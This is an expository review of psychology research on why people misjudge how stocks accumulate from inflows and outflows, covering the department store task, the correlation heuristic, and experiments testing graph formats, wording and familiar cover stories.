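# Interventions to improve human reasoning about stocks and flows

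## What the accumulation error is and how it is tested

A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down over time, such as the water in a bathtub, the money in a bank account or a government's debt. A flow is the rate at which something enters a stock (an inflow) or leaves it (an outflow). Stocks and flows have different units, such as litres for the water in a tub and litres per minute for the water coming from the tap. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the number of active cases in an area was a stock, with new cases as the inflow and recoveries and deaths as the outflow (*Interpreting time-series COVID data*, 2021).

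Many people cannot work out how a stock will change from its inflow and outflow, though nearly everyone deals with stocks daily. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, named this difficulty stock-flow failure and found it even among graduate students with degrees in science and engineering. They worry about it because public policy depends on such judgements. A government that cuts its deficit still adds to its debt until it runs a surplus. Carbon dioxide keeps building up in the atmosphere while emissions fall, as long as emissions exceed what natural processes remove. A voter who misses this will expect a modest cut in the deficit or in emissions to stop the buildup, which takes a deep cut.

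### The rule, with a worked example

Net flow is inflow minus outflow. The stock at the end of any period equals the stock at the end of the period before, plus what came in, minus what went out. In symbols, where S is the stock, I the inflow, O the outflow and t the number of the period:

S(t) = S(t−1) + I(t) − O(t)

For flows that vary continuously, the same rule is dS/dt = I − O, so the slope of the stock's curve at any moment equals the net flow at that moment. Applying the rule does not require calculus. A stock rises while its inflow exceeds its outflow, falls while the outflow is larger, and stays constant while the two are equal. Whether the inflow is growing or shrinking does not by itself determine whether the stock rises or falls. For example, when someone slowly closes a tap, the tub keeps filling as long as water enters faster than it drains.

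Cronin and colleagues built a small example that a reader can check by hand. People enter and leave a department store over 12 minutes. The last column below is the running total of the net flow, which equals the change in the number of people in the store since the start.

| Minute | Entering | Leaving | Net flow | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +6 |
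| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +7 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | +9 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +10 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | +12 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +12 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | +10 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | +1 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | −3 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | −8 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | −12 |

The store is fullest in minutes 6 and 7, with 12 more people than at the start, and emptiest at the end, with 12 fewer. Cronin and colleagues take minute 7 as the correct answer for when it is fullest and accept a minute either side. The table does not give the number of people in the store at the start, but neither answer depends on it, because adding the same number to every entry in the last column would not change when the peak and low point occur.

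Someone who understands the rule can skip the addition. Until minute 6, more people enter than leave, so the store is filling. From minute 8, more leave than enter, so it is emptying. The peak therefore lies between those times, and the low point must be at the start or the end. It is at the end, because the store loses 24 people after the peak and gains only 12 before it.

### The department store task

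The original version of this problem covers 30 minutes and shows the flows as two jagged lines on a graph. Sterman (2002) introduced it in the lecture *All models are wrong*. He and Linda Booth Sweeney had found that students did badly when they had to draw the level of water in a bathtub, but a sceptic could blame difficulty with graphs, difficulty with arithmetic or lack of time. Sterman wanted a test that would separate those explanations from a failure to understand accumulation.

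The task has four questions. The first two are when the most people entered the store and when the most left, and anyone who can read the graph and tell the lines apart will get these right. The other two concern the stock, and are when the most people were in the store and when the fewest were. For each question, people name a minute or tick a box for "can't be determined". The important moments on the graph are far enough apart that a wrong answer reveals something about how the person reached it. Entries peak in minute 4 and the net inflow peaks in minute 8. The lines cross in minute 13, when the store is fullest. The net outflow is greatest in minute 17, departures peak in minute 21, and the store is emptiest in minute 30.

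Cronin and colleagues report a baseline for 173 graduate students, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who did the task at the start of a course on systems thinking. All had taken calculus, and 71% held a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Nearly all answered the two flow questions correctly (96% and 95%), but fewer than half answered the stock questions correctly (44% for when the stock was largest and 31% for when it was smallest).

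The wrong answers followed a pattern. Asked for the fullest moment, 29% of the students chose the minute of greatest net inflow, and asked for the emptiest, 30% chose the minute of greatest net outflow. Another 17% and 25%, respectively, answered "can't be determined". Very few picked the peak of entries alone or of departures alone, so most of those who erred by naming a minute had at least seen that both lines mattered, but they chose the point where the gap between the lines was widest.

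Misjudging the areas explains little of this. To find the emptiest moment on the graph, students had to see that the area between the lines is larger after minute 13 than before it. A student who knew the rule but misjudged the areas would have chosen the start, and only 7% did. When Cronin and colleagues asked 12 support staff at MIT's business school which area was larger, all 12 answered correctly.

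Sterman's lecture gives nearly the same results for 172 MIT students, with 94% correct on each flow question and 42% and 30% on the stock questions. The two samples come from the same school and the same procedure and may well overlap, so they hardly count as independent findings. A later MIT class of 255 did somewhat better on the stock questions, at 51% and 38%. MIT students are unusually well trained, so their scores are a poor guide to how the general public would do. Cronin and colleagues gave a similar graph to 37 undergraduates at George Mason University and found only 19% and 22% correct on the stock questions.

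Researchers still use the task. *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?* (2023) gave it to 90 science and engineering students at the Indian Institute of Technology Mandi.

### The correlation heuristic

Cronin and colleagues attribute the pattern of wrong answers to what they call the correlation heuristic, the mistaken assumption that a stock follows the same pattern over time as its inflow or net flow. In the 12-minute example, this would mean that the number of people in the store peaks in minute 2, when the net inflow is largest. At that point the store has gained 6 people and is only halfway to its peak. The heuristic would also place the low point in minute 9, when 13 people leave and 4 enter. After that minute the store still holds one more person than it did at the start, and it keeps emptying for three more minutes. The stock rises fastest when the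 net inflow is largest, but the size of the net inflow doesn't show how large the stock is.

As Cronin and colleagues point out, matching causes to effects by their shape is often sensible. People who eat more of a poisonous mushroom, for example, get sicker. It also works for stocks in one special case, when the net flow grows exponentially. If a stock starts at 1 and the net flow doubles each period, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, the stock also doubles, to 2, 4, 8 and 16. In continuous form, a net flow of e^(gt), where g is the growth rate, accumulates to e^(gt)/g, which is the same curve multiplied by a constant. No other kind of curve has this property. A different starting level adds a fixed amount to the stock, which matters less as the curve climbs.

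The stock and the net flow stop following the same pattern when the net flow stops growing. If the net flow in the example stays at 8 after the fourth period, the stock keeps climbing, to 24 and then 32, though someone using the heuristic would expect it to level off. If the net flow drops to 4 instead, the stock still rises, from 16 to 20. Cronin and colleagues note that many economic series have grown roughly exponentially for decades, and that the United States deficit and national debt moved closely together from 1950 to 2005, with a correlation of 0.80. Someone who learned from that record would have seen the heuristic work year after year, but would go wrong when the deficit began to shrink.

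In *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic systems*, Cronin and Gonzalez (2007) observed that nearly all the wrong answers on the store task fell on the most eye-catching points of the graph, the peaks of the lines and the widest gaps between them. A rival explanation for these errors is that people may hold no belief about how stocks behave, and simply write down the point that stands out when a question asks for "the most".

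To avoid this problem, Cronin and colleagues dropped the questions about single moments and asked 282 MIT students to draw the number of people in the store over the whole 30 minutes, directly beneath a graph of the flows. Each student received one of eight patterns. The scoring was lenient and required only that the path rise, fall or stay level in the right places, and steepen or flatten correctly. Even so, 46% drew a wrong path, and 71% of the wrong paths had exactly the shape of the inflow or the net flow. In one pattern, the inflow climbed steadily but stayed below the outflow, so the number of people in the store fell throughout. Of the students who got this pattern wrong, 44% drew the number rising with the inflow.

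These drawings are better evidence for the heuristic than the chosen minutes are, because they cover the whole course of the stock. They are not quite conclusive, because a student with no idea how to proceed may copy the nearest curve without believing that stocks resemble flows. Correcting the error depends on why people make it. A different display might be enough if the graph draws people's attention to the wrong features, but if people lack the principle, somebody has to teach it to them or do the calculation for them.

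The heuristic accounts for only part of the error. In the baseline, about half of the wrong answers about when the stock was highest fit the heuristic, and close to a third were "can't be determined".

### Other tests

Three other tests recur in this research, all of which ask for a drawing.

- In the graphical department store task, which is the drawing exercise just described, people sketch the stock beneath a graph of its flows.
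- In the bathtub task, people see a picture of a tub with graphs of the tap and the drain and sketch the quantity of water; Sterman reports that 36% of MIT graduate students succeeded when the net flow followed a sawtooth.
- In the climate task, people read how carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere and then sketch the future emissions that would let its concentration level off.

Scores on different tests cannot be compared directly because they depend heavily on the pattern of the flows. Even within the drawing exercise, success ranged from 83% when both flows were constant to 19% when the inflow followed an S-shaped curve. A gain of 20 percentage points from one test to another could come entirely from an easier graph.

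### What an intervention study must show

Suppose a teacher gives a class the department store task, spends an hour on stocks and flows, gives the task again and finds that scores have gone up. Sterman, in *Does formal system dynamics training improve people’s understanding of accumulation?*, went through the earlier studies of such courses and showed how little a result like this can establish. (System dynamics is the field that models stocks, flows and feedback.)

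The first thing missing is a comparison group that takes the same tests without the lesson. Scores may rise because students learn from other classes, because a second attempt is easier, or because who is in the class changes. In one study that Sterman examined, 94 students took a test and a 90-minute crash course, but only 64 of them took the later test. If the weaker students stayed away, the average would rise even if nobody had learned anything. Researchers should assign the lesson at random, because groups formed in other ways tend to differ. Another study compared a system dynamics class with a research methods class, but the two groups differed in age and other ways, so Sterman would not attribute the larger gain to the system dynamics course.

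The post-test should also be a different problem from the pre-test. The store task has only two stock questions, and a student who remembers "13 and 30" from the discussion after the pre-test will score full marks. A new problem makes the comparison group even more important, because the two problems may differ in difficulty, and a change in one group's score then means little. At MIT, Sterman dealt with this by comparing his students' drawings after part of the course with those an earlier class had made on its first day.

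Transfer means success on a new problem after learning on another. It is near if the problems look alike and far if they share only their structure. After a lesson about a store, a question about another store with different numbers tests near transfer, and a question about public debt tests far transfer. *Experience in a Climate Microworld* (2018) points out that when a test repeats the problem people practiced in a climate simulation, nobody can tell whether they learned how emissions and absorption change the concentration or just got used to the particular numbers and story. (A microworld is a simplified simulation in which people make repeated decisions and see the results.) Research on learning gives reason to doubt that the learning will carry over to other subjects, because people often fail to apply a method from one subject to another even when the structure is identical.

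A student can learn to solve the store task by looking for the point where the inflow and outflow lines cross. This shortcut works on Sterman's graph, so only a new problem where it fails will expose it. The shortcut gives no answer when the inflow stays above the outflow throughout and the stock is highest at the end, and it gives the wrong answer when the outflow starts out larger, because the stock is then lowest at the crossing.

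Last, a study needs a delayed test, because people tested at the end of a lesson on stocks can tell what kind of reasoning is expected. Sterman did not know whether his own students would still recognise a stock years later, outside the classroom and without any cue that the problem was about accumulation. He called for studies that follow people over long periods without reminding them of the subject.

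Even when a study meets all these conditions, researchers need to specify whether the intervention improved answers, understanding or decisions, which are separate outcomes. A shopper who says "minute 7" where she would once have said "minute 2" gives a better answer, whether she reasoned it out or read it off a running total on a screen. She understands better if she can explain why the store keeps filling while the net inflow shrinks, and can apply the same reasoning to a debt. A manager deciding when to open more tills makes a better decision if the extra staff arrive for the peak. He may do this by using the running total, without understanding accumulation. He may also know exactly when the store will be fullest but call the staff too late because he forgot how long they take to arrive.

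*Understanding patterns of accumulation* (2024) shows why it is useful to measure decisions directly. In one of its experiments, prompting people to make a forecast improved their accuracy on a choice between two options, while practice in reading the graph brought no clear advantage. The better choices do not establish whether anyone understood accumulation better.

The importance of each criterion depends on the purpose of the intervention. A lesson that fails to transfer has largely failed, because students will face new stock problems without the teacher. A decision aid, such as a calculated total or a projection shown to people while they decide, can be useful even if they learn nothing from it, as long as it is correct and available whenever they need it.

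## Changing how the flows are presented

A graph of people entering and leaving a store does not show how many people are inside, and its most noticeable features are the peaks and the widest gaps between the lines. If these features mislead people who do understand stocks, a different display or a reworded question should prevent much of the error without any teaching. If people don't understand how flows change a stock, a new format will mostly change which mistake they make.

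Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, cite a study by Korzilius and colleagues in which people thought aloud while doing the department store task. Most concentrated on the peaks and the differences between them.

### Simpler graphs

Cronin and Gonzalez tried simplifying the graph and removing some of the tempting points. Each of 71 students saw two graphs covering either 5 or 21 minutes. On some, the lines for people entering and leaving rose in parallel throughout, and on others they rose in parallel to a peak and then fell. The gap between the lines stayed constant, so the number of people in the store changed steadily in one direction and was highest and lowest at the two ends of the graph.

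A student could solve the five-minute version with a few small sums, but only 37% correctly named the minute when the store was fullest if the lines rose throughout, and 36% if the lines had a peak. For the 21-minute versions, the figures were 36% and 23%. Neither shortening the graph nor removing the peak made a statistically reliable difference.

The wrong answers did change. With parallel lines, 56% of students answered "cannot be determined" to the stock questions, compared with about 11% in an earlier experiment with Sterman's jagged graph. Cronin and Gonzalez suggest this happened because both lines peak in the same minute. A student who assumed that the store was fullest when inflow peaked and emptiest when outflow peaked would have to say that it was fullest and emptiest at the same time. Many apparently noticed the contradiction but had no other way to find the answer.

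Cronin and Gonzalez found that the look of the graph affected which wrong answer students gave, but roughly two-thirds of students were wrong whichever graph they saw. These results only partly support their conclusion that the graph itself, by directing attention to the flows and away from the stock, was the critical source of difficulty.

### Line graph, bar graph, table or text

In their first experiment, Cronin and colleagues tested whether graphs are the problem by checking if people do better without one. They randomly assigned 271 MIT graduate students to see the 12-minute store example as a line graph, a bar graph, a table or a paragraph of text that went through the data minute by minute. Everyone answered the same four questions and had as much time as they needed.

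Each alternative had a feature that might help. A line suggests a continuous flow, like water, and bars suit a count of separate people. The table and the text give the numbers directly, so readers don't have to read them off an axis, and the table also lines them up for subtraction. Cronin and colleagues report results for 264 of the students.

| Format | Students | Most entering | Most leaving | Store fullest | Store emptiest |
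|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph | 63 | 94% | 87% | 52% | 41% |
| Bar graph | 64 | 95% | 95% | 69% | 55% |
| Table | 78 | 83% | 77% | 54% | 45% |
| Text | 59 | 86% | 75% | 47% | 42% |

Replacing the graph with a table of numbers did not help. Students with either kind of graph read the flows better than students with the table. They also did slightly better on the stock questions (61% against 51% for when the stock was highest, and 48% against 44% for when it was lowest), though chance could easily explain those two differences. About half the students with the table missed the peak, even though they had every figure they needed to calculate a running total.

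Cutting the data from 30 minutes to 12 also did little to improve scores. The line-graph group scored 52% and 41%, compared with 44% and 31% for the earlier class that used the 30-minute graph. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two classes took the course in different years.

The bar graph is the only format that might have helped. Students who saw bars scored 17 percentage points higher than those who saw lines on the question of when the store was fullest (p = .07), and 14 points higher on when it was emptiest (p = .16). A p value of .07 means that if the two formats were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur in about 7 of every 100 such experiments. The same students answered both questions, so the second result adds less evidence than it would if it came from different students.

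Cronin and colleagues fairly call this weak support at best for bar graphs, but it is also weak evidence against them. With about 60 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gain on the first question runs from roughly zero to 33 points. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 24 points, but would miss a gain of 17 points about half the time. Reliably detecting a 17-point gain would take around 130 people per group. So the experiment shows that bar graphs don't eliminate the error, but leaves open whether they help one student in six.

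Bars may help by making students less likely to mistake the minute of greatest net inflow for the fullest moment. Among students who missed the fullest moment, 44% of those with the line graph chose the minute of greatest net inflow, compared with 16% with bars, 3% with the table and 6% with text. At that minute the gap between inflow and outflow is widest, which is easy to see between two lines and harder to see among bars, and in a table the reader has to subtract to find it. The percentages imply that about 12 students chose that minute with the line graph and 3 with bars, while 13 in each of these two groups answered "can't be determined". The bar group had 11 more correct answers than the line graph group, close to the difference of about 9 in how many chose the minute of greatest net inflow.

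This display seems to have kept some capable students from the tempting mistake of choosing the point where the gap is widest. But hiding that point is not enough for people who have no method for finding the right one. The table and the text hid it even better, and the students who used them were no more accurate than those with the line graph. About half or more of their wrong answers were "can't be determined", and most of the rest were scattered over other minutes.

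### Asking in words

Fischer's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Dynamic Systems and Non-linearity* (2015), disputes the conclusion that format matters little. The text in the MIT experiment still listed 24 numbers, which Fischer argues encourages people to calculate when they only need to notice which flow is larger. A verbal problem, as she uses the term, describes how the flows compare and has few numbers or none.

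Fischer and Christina Degen first tested whether people were trying to calculate. They gave 170 people versions of the standard tasks, some of which gave the size of the stock at the start, for example that 32 customers were already in the store. This number doesn't affect when the store is fullest, but in the text version, success rose from 40% to 80% when it was included. In a drawing version, where people had to sketch flows that would produce a given stock, success rose from 16% to 40% when the problem gave the starting number and also showed both flows as lines, instead of showing one as a dot as the original had.

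Forty points is a very large gain for one extra sentence, and Fischer takes it as evidence that people try to add up the flows and get stuck without a starting point. Some may also believe that a problem with a missing number has no answer. In the MIT text group, 47% identified the fullest moment correctly, and about half of the others answered "can't be determined". If all of those students had answered correctly when given a starting number, success would have been a little over 70%, so this belief could account for much of the gain.

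Either way, a person who starts from 32, adds the arrivals, subtracts the departures and finds the peak is applying the rule of accumulation. That understanding is real but incomplete, because the person has not seen that the timing of the peak doesn't depend on the starting number. The result is evidence against the view that most people lack the principle altogether, but it applies only to problems with numbers to add. In the drawing exercise by Cronin and colleagues, which had no numerical scale, nearly half the students drew a wrong path even though they could see the starting level on the page.

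The second experiment, by Fischer, Degen and Joachim Funke, had 107 participants, some of them students at Heidelberg and others from the general population, with an average age of 48. It had two parts. In the first, people saw graphs of two flows, once for carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and once for children on a playground, and answered four questions about each:

- Reading a value or pattern off the graph: 97% correct.
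- Stating what the flows would do to the stock: 83%.
- Stating how the flows would have to compare for the stock to fall (carbon dioxide) or stay constant (playground): 89%.
- Drawing the answer to the previous question: 57%.

The last two figures come from the same people answering the same question, so the 32-point drop must come from having to draw the answer. On the playground problem, the inflow has to equal the outflow, and only 35% drew this correctly. Another 22% drew two clearly separate parallel lines. Many of these people had just said that the flows must be equal, and seem to have drawn parallel lines to show this. A researcher who saw only the drawings would have concluded that they did not understand accumulation.

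This is good evidence that tests that require drawing, including the climate task, understate what people know. It doesn't explain the low scores on the department store task, where people only have to name a minute. The 83% on the second question also shows that people can do well on a stock question with a flow graph in front of them, so the graph alone doesn't explain the low scores.

In the second part, each person got one purely verbal problem with three possible answers. In the bathtub problem, someone was filling a leaky tub, and participants had to choose what to do with the tap to keep the water at its present level (98% answered correctly). In the piggy bank problem, they had to choose a way to make the savings grow (90% correct). In the third problem, carbon dioxide emissions were twice as high as absorption, and participants had to choose what would happen to the concentration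 if emissions fell by 30% (70% correct).

The bathtub and piggy bank scores are weak evidence about the usual error. The correct way to stop the tub from filling any further is to turn the tap down a little, which a person relying on the correlation heuristic would also say. The answer options in the piggy bank problem compared what goes in with what comes out, so they contained most of the rule. The carbon dioxide problem is a much better test because the heuristic gives the wrong answer. Emissions drop from 100 to 70 units but still exceed absorption, which is 50, so the concentration keeps rising, whereas the heuristic predicts a fall. The score of 70%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three options, suggests that many people understood this. However, only about a third of the sample got this problem, and nobody answered a graph version of it for comparison.

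These problems also required much less work than the text list in the MIT experiment. To find the fullest minute from the list, a student has to compare arrivals with departures in each minute, notice when the larger flow changes, and conclude that the peak comes at that point. The carbon dioxide problem states the comparison in half a sentence, and it needs updating only once. The same flow stays larger throughout, and students have to give a direction of change rather than a time. The gain therefore can't be attributed simply to presenting the flows in words, and most of it probably comes from not having to search through time.

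An earlier abstract, *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design*, reports about 80% success on purely verbal problems among 277 people. This is probably not separate confirmation, since the two experiments in the thesis had 170 and 107 participants, which also add up to 277.

### Asking about the whole pattern

Fischer and Cleotilde Gonzalez ran an experiment on how the questions are asked. They drew on perception research in which people look at a large shape made of small ones, such as a triangle built from little squares. Some people attend more to the large shape (global processing) and others to the small ones (local processing). Fischer and Gonzalez argue that a flow graph also has these two levels. The number entering in minute 8 is a local detail, and the relation between the two lines over the whole half hour is the global pattern. The original questions use the phrase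 "during which minute", which may lead people to look for a single point.

The 148 participants, recruited online, each answered two sets of questions, in random order, about the same graph. One set was the original, without the "can't be determined" option. The other asked whether more people entered or left the store between minutes 1 and 14, and then between minutes 14 and 30. It then asked whether the number of people in the store was increasing, decreasing or stable in each period.

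Among the 43 people who had received no other manipulation, 19% and 16% answered the two original stock questions correctly, compared with 65% and 84% for the new ones. Across the sample, people who were more confident in their answers to the new questions were more often right, while confidence in answers to the original questions was unrelated to accuracy.

Much of the gap comes from an easier test. The new questions had three possible answers, where the original had thirty. If everyone who didn't know the answer had guessed, scores of 65% and 84% would mean that about 48% and 76% knew it. The new questions also divide the graph where the lines cross, which is when the store is fullest, so people don't have to work out the hardest part of the solution. And the stock questions come straight after two that ask which flow is larger. Fischer and Gonzalez reply that earlier research found no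 effect of asking about the flows first. But the questions in that research asked when each flow peaked, which does not show whether the store is filling. Fischer and Gonzalez also raise the possibility that some people matched "entering" with "increasing" and "leaving" with "decreasing" because the words go together.

People who answered the new questions first got 19% of the original stock questions right, compared with 18% for people who had not yet seen the new questions. Most of the first group had just said, using the same graph, that the store filled until minute 14 and emptied afterwards, but moments later most of the group could not say when it was fullest.

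Many people can therefore tell which way a stock is moving when asked about a specific period, but they do not use this knowledge on their own to locate a peak. The new questions reveal some understanding that the original task misses, though answering them taught people nothing they could use, even on the same graph.

Fischer and Gonzalez also tried to change how people looked at things in general, by showing them maps of seven American states before the store task. One group described the shape of each state, another described the location of its capital, and a third named something typical of the state. The map exercise made no difference over the whole sample. Among the 71 people who did the original task straight after the maps, the shape group got 27% right, the capital group 12% and the third group 17%. Neither of the first two groups differed reliably from the third. The reported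 p value of .048 for the gap between 27% and 12% fits a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about .10. A pilot with 204 people had found a similar but smaller gap, 9% against 4%.

Whether people tend to focus on the whole or on details may also matter. In the group of 43, people who tended to match figures by their large shape got 24% of the original stock questions right, compared with 8% for those who matched them by their small shapes. The evidence for this difference is about as weak as it is for the maps.

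### The shape of the curves

If people reason better because they attend to the whole graph, making its overall pattern easier to see should improve their answers. Gonzalez and colleagues tested this with 957 people online. Earlier comparisons of flow patterns were flawed because more complicated flows usually produce a more complicated stock, and either could make the problem harder. Gonzalez and colleagues changed only the lines showing the flows and kept the stock's course the same, rising to one peak and then falling.

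They drew 18 graphs, which varied in three ways. The lines crossed at minute 10, 15 or 20. The larger of the two areas between the lines was two, three or four times the size of the smaller, and it lay either before or after the crossing. Every participant first judged which area was larger in each of the 18 graphs, then did the department store task with one of the graphs, chosen at random.

People judged the areas more accurately when the lines crossed in the middle or on the right, when the areas differed more, and when the larger area came first, though accuracy was about 98% overall. On the stock questions, only 18% correctly said when the store was fullest and 13% when it was emptiest, and none of these three features made a detectable difference. About 320 people saw each crossing point and each size ratio, enough for a simple comparison to detect a difference of around 9 percentage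 points.

People who judged the areas more accurately were no better at the stock questions. Gonzalez and colleagues calculate that their data are 19 to 29 times more likely if the two abilities are unrelated than if they are related. But 59% of people judged all 18 graphs perfectly, so accuracy on the area task varied little, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

This experiment also weakens the case for directing people's attention to the whole pattern. Just before the store task, everyone had compared areas 18 times, which is very direct practice in looking at the overall shape. Their scores were still no higher than the 19% and 16% in Fischer and Gonzalez's untreated group, which was also recruited online. Gonzalez and colleagues note that fewer people than usual made the typical error of choosing the greatest net flow, possibly because of this exercise, but more of them answered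 "cannot be determined". The same thing happened with parallel lines.

### Drawing the flows as small stocks

In *Does the modification of the representation format affect stock-flow-thinking?*, Brockhaus, Arnold and colleagues at Chemnitz University of Technology changed the display more drastically. They started from the idea that people confuse flows with stocks, so they drew each minute's flow as a small stock that would go into or come out of the large one. One version showed small tubs of water for each minute, and another showed passengers getting on and off a bus.

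Ninety students each solved three problems. Thirty students worked with tubs, 30 with passengers and 30 with line graphs. After adjustment for sex and field of study, scores on a scale from 0 to 6 were 2.5 points higher with tubs and 2.2 points higher with passengers than with line graphs. These are the largest gains from any change of display on problems that ask for the whole course of the stock. Men outscored women with line graphs, but this gap nearly disappeared with tubs and passengers.

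But the answer sheets also differed. Students with line graphs drew a curve on blank axes, while the tub group marked the water level for each minute on a row of empty tubs, and the bus group shaded one box for every passenger on board. The tub and bus sheets lead people through a running total, one minute at a time. All 90 students then did two more problems with line graphs, and those who had worked with pictures did no better than the others.

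Later work from Chemnitz suggests that the answer sheet mattered. In *Iconic signs and stock flow performance*, Brockhaus and Sedlmeier (2018) report that pictures helped substantially only when people calculated the stock for each moment. Follow-up experiments, which instead asked when the stock was largest and smallest, found a smaller advantage. *Using pictograms improves the understanding of Stock-Flow Systems* asked the same kind of question to test basic understanding. In the 2018 experiment, 25 people saw births and deaths as babies and coffins, or as plus and minus signs, and also as a line graph. With the signs, 36% answered the stock questions correctly, against 32% and 24% with lines. People who began with the signs did better than those who began with lines, but with only 25 participants this is weak evidence.

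The pictures are therefore best seen as an aid to calculation. They make each step of the sum concrete, and people who follow the steps reach the right answer. A later section covers displays that go further by doing the whole sum and showing the resulting stock.

### Plotting the net flow

None of these experiments tested a single line for the net flow, which may be the most obvious alternative. People would not have to subtract the outflow from the inflow, and they could see at a glance whether the stock was rising (line above zero) or falling (line below zero).

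Spiller (2019) comes closest, with research on how people judge the same data shown as a stock or as a net flow. Suppose a country adds 250,000 jobs one month and 150,000 the next. A graph of jobs added slopes down, while a graph of total jobs slopes up. Spiller argues that the choice of graph can systematically shift the conclusions people draw, even though both graphs contain the same information apart from the starting level. This research concerns people's impressions of the data, not whether they can work out one graph from the other.

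A net flow graph might not help with the store task. In the 12-minute example, the line would reach zero in minute 7, when the store is fullest, but it would peak in minute 2, which is the answer the correlation heuristic gives. With two lines, people at least have to look for the widest gap to make this mistake, whereas with one line the wrong answer would be the peak of the graph. Shading the area above zero and labelling it "filling" might direct people to the point where the line crosses zero instead, and an experiment could easily compare the two versions.

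## Familiar settings, analogies and reframing

Most people can say what happens to a bath when water runs in faster than it drains. If they know this but don't think of it when they see a graph of shoppers, they may need only a reminder. Cronin and colleagues took this idea from research on logic puzzles. People do badly at checking an abstract rule about cards, such as "a card with a vowel on one side must have an even number on the other." They do much better when the rule is that an employee who gets a weekday off must have worked at the weekend, though the logic is the same.

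Researchers have tried three ways to remind people of familiar stocks and flows. One is to change the cover story, keeping the graph and questions but describing the flows as water instead of shoppers. Another is to add an analogy to the original problem, for example that the atmosphere fills with carbon dioxide as a bath fills with water. The third is to reframe a real problem by restating all of it, including the goal, so that stabilising carbon dioxide becomes keeping a debt from growing.

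To use a bath as an analogy for carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, people first have to think of the bath. They then have to match water with carbon dioxide, the tap with emissions, the drain with natural absorption, and the water level with the concentration. Finally, they have to carry over the rule that the level holds steady only when as much comes in as goes out. This assumes that they know the rule for baths. Mentioning the bath and listing the matching parts removes the first two steps, but people still have to apply the rule themselves. Reframing puts the whole problem in familiar terms, so they don't have to match anything.

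### Familiar cover stories

Cronin and colleagues randomly assigned 47 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University to one of three versions of the store task. The lines on the graph showed shoppers entering and leaving, water running into and out of a bathtub, or the speeds of two cars travelling in the same direction. For the cars, the stock was the distance between them. The researchers expected the tub and the cars to be easier, because people watch the level when they fill a container and the gap when they drive, but rarely keep track of how many people are in a shop.

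| Story | Students | Largest inflow | Largest outflow | Stock highest | Stock lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 18 | 100% | 100% | 22% | 17% |
| Bathtub | 13 | 85% | 77% | 23% | 31% |
| Two cars | 16 | 100% | 100% | 38% | 31% |

None of the differences on the stock questions was statistically reliable, and Cronin and colleagues concluded that people have trouble applying the rule even where accumulation is obvious. But the groups were small. On the question of when the stock was highest, 4 of 18 people were right with the store, 3 of 13 with the tub and 6 of 16 with the cars. Compared with the store, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the tub runs from a loss of about 29 percentage points to a gain of about 31, and for the cars from a loss of 15 to a gain of 46. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a rise from 22% to around 70% or more. The results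 make it very unlikely that a bathtub story lets most people solve the problem, but they don't rule out a gain large enough to be useful in teaching.

Familiarity with baths may also be less useful than it sounds. Newell, Kary and colleagues (2013) point out in *Managing our debt* that someone running a bath puts in the plug, watches the level and makes one decision, to turn off the tap. The outflow is zero unless the tub leaks, so running baths gives no practice in comparing two changing flows.

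People who work with a particular stock do get such practice. Doctors, for example, monitor the fluid going into and out of a patient who cannot drink. *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure* (Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter, 2010) compared 180 medical students with 180 undergraduates from another school in the same city. Each student answered the four questions for one of six problems. Four of the problems were medical, and all six used the graph from the store task. The table gives the percentages of students who correctly said when the stock was highest.

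| Stock | Inflow and outflow | Medical students | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body fluids | Intravenous fluid and urine | 33% | 3% |
| Bone tissue | Activity of the cells that build bone and the cells that break it down | 14% | 13% |
| Blood glucose | Production of glucagon and insulin | 6% | 0% |
| Body temperature | Attempts to stay warm and to cool down | 7% | 3% |
| Body weight | Energy consumed and expended | 47% | 30% |
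| People in a store | People entering and leaving | 69% | 27% |

The medical students did better overall, with 29% correct against 13% for the undergraduates, but medical knowledge does not explain this well. Their largest advantage was on the store problem, which requires no medical knowledge, and they did about as badly as the undergraduates on three of the four medical problems. Medical students with more years of medical school did no better than those with fewer. The medical students may simply have been stronger students. They also took the test online after answering an email, whereas the undergraduates took it on paper at a student centre for a candy bar. The medical students averaged only a year and a half of training, so the comparison is weak evidence about experienced doctors.

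The results suggest that a cover story can make the task much harder. With an identical graph, medical students' success rate fell from 69% on the store problem to 6% on the glucose problem. Part of the drop may come from a flaw in the glucose problem. Glucagon and insulin are hormones that raise and lower blood glucose, so their production is not a flow of glucose, and a student who knows the physiology has some reason to doubt the intended answer. The fluids problem doesn't have this flaw, because both lines measure fluid, but two-thirds of the medical students were still wrong about when the patient's fluids were highest.

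Knowing a lot about a setting can also distract people. In *Knowing how and knowing when*, Sterner, Adawi and colleagues (2019) asked people to explain their answers to a problem about carbon dioxide. In about 17% of the explanations, people focused on topics such as population growth and deforestation, and predicted what would happen to emissions instead of working out what the problem required.

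### Asking for the rule directly

If people know the rule and only fail to think of it, they should be able to state it when asked. Sterner and colleagues tested this with 214 people taking an open online course on sustainability. Participants first did a version of the climate task, in which they saw that atmospheric carbon dioxide would level off by 2050 and chose which of four graphs of emissions and uptake would cause this. Only 21% chose the correct graph, in which the two lines meet.

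The researchers then randomly gave each person one of three follow-ups. One group answered a question about how emissions and uptake must compare for the amount of carbon dioxide to stabilise. The correct option was "Emissions should reduce to and stay equal to the uptake". A second group answered the same question about water in a bathtub, and a third read an explanation that compared the atmosphere to a bathtub. Everyone then did the original task again. Nobody was told whether their answers were right.

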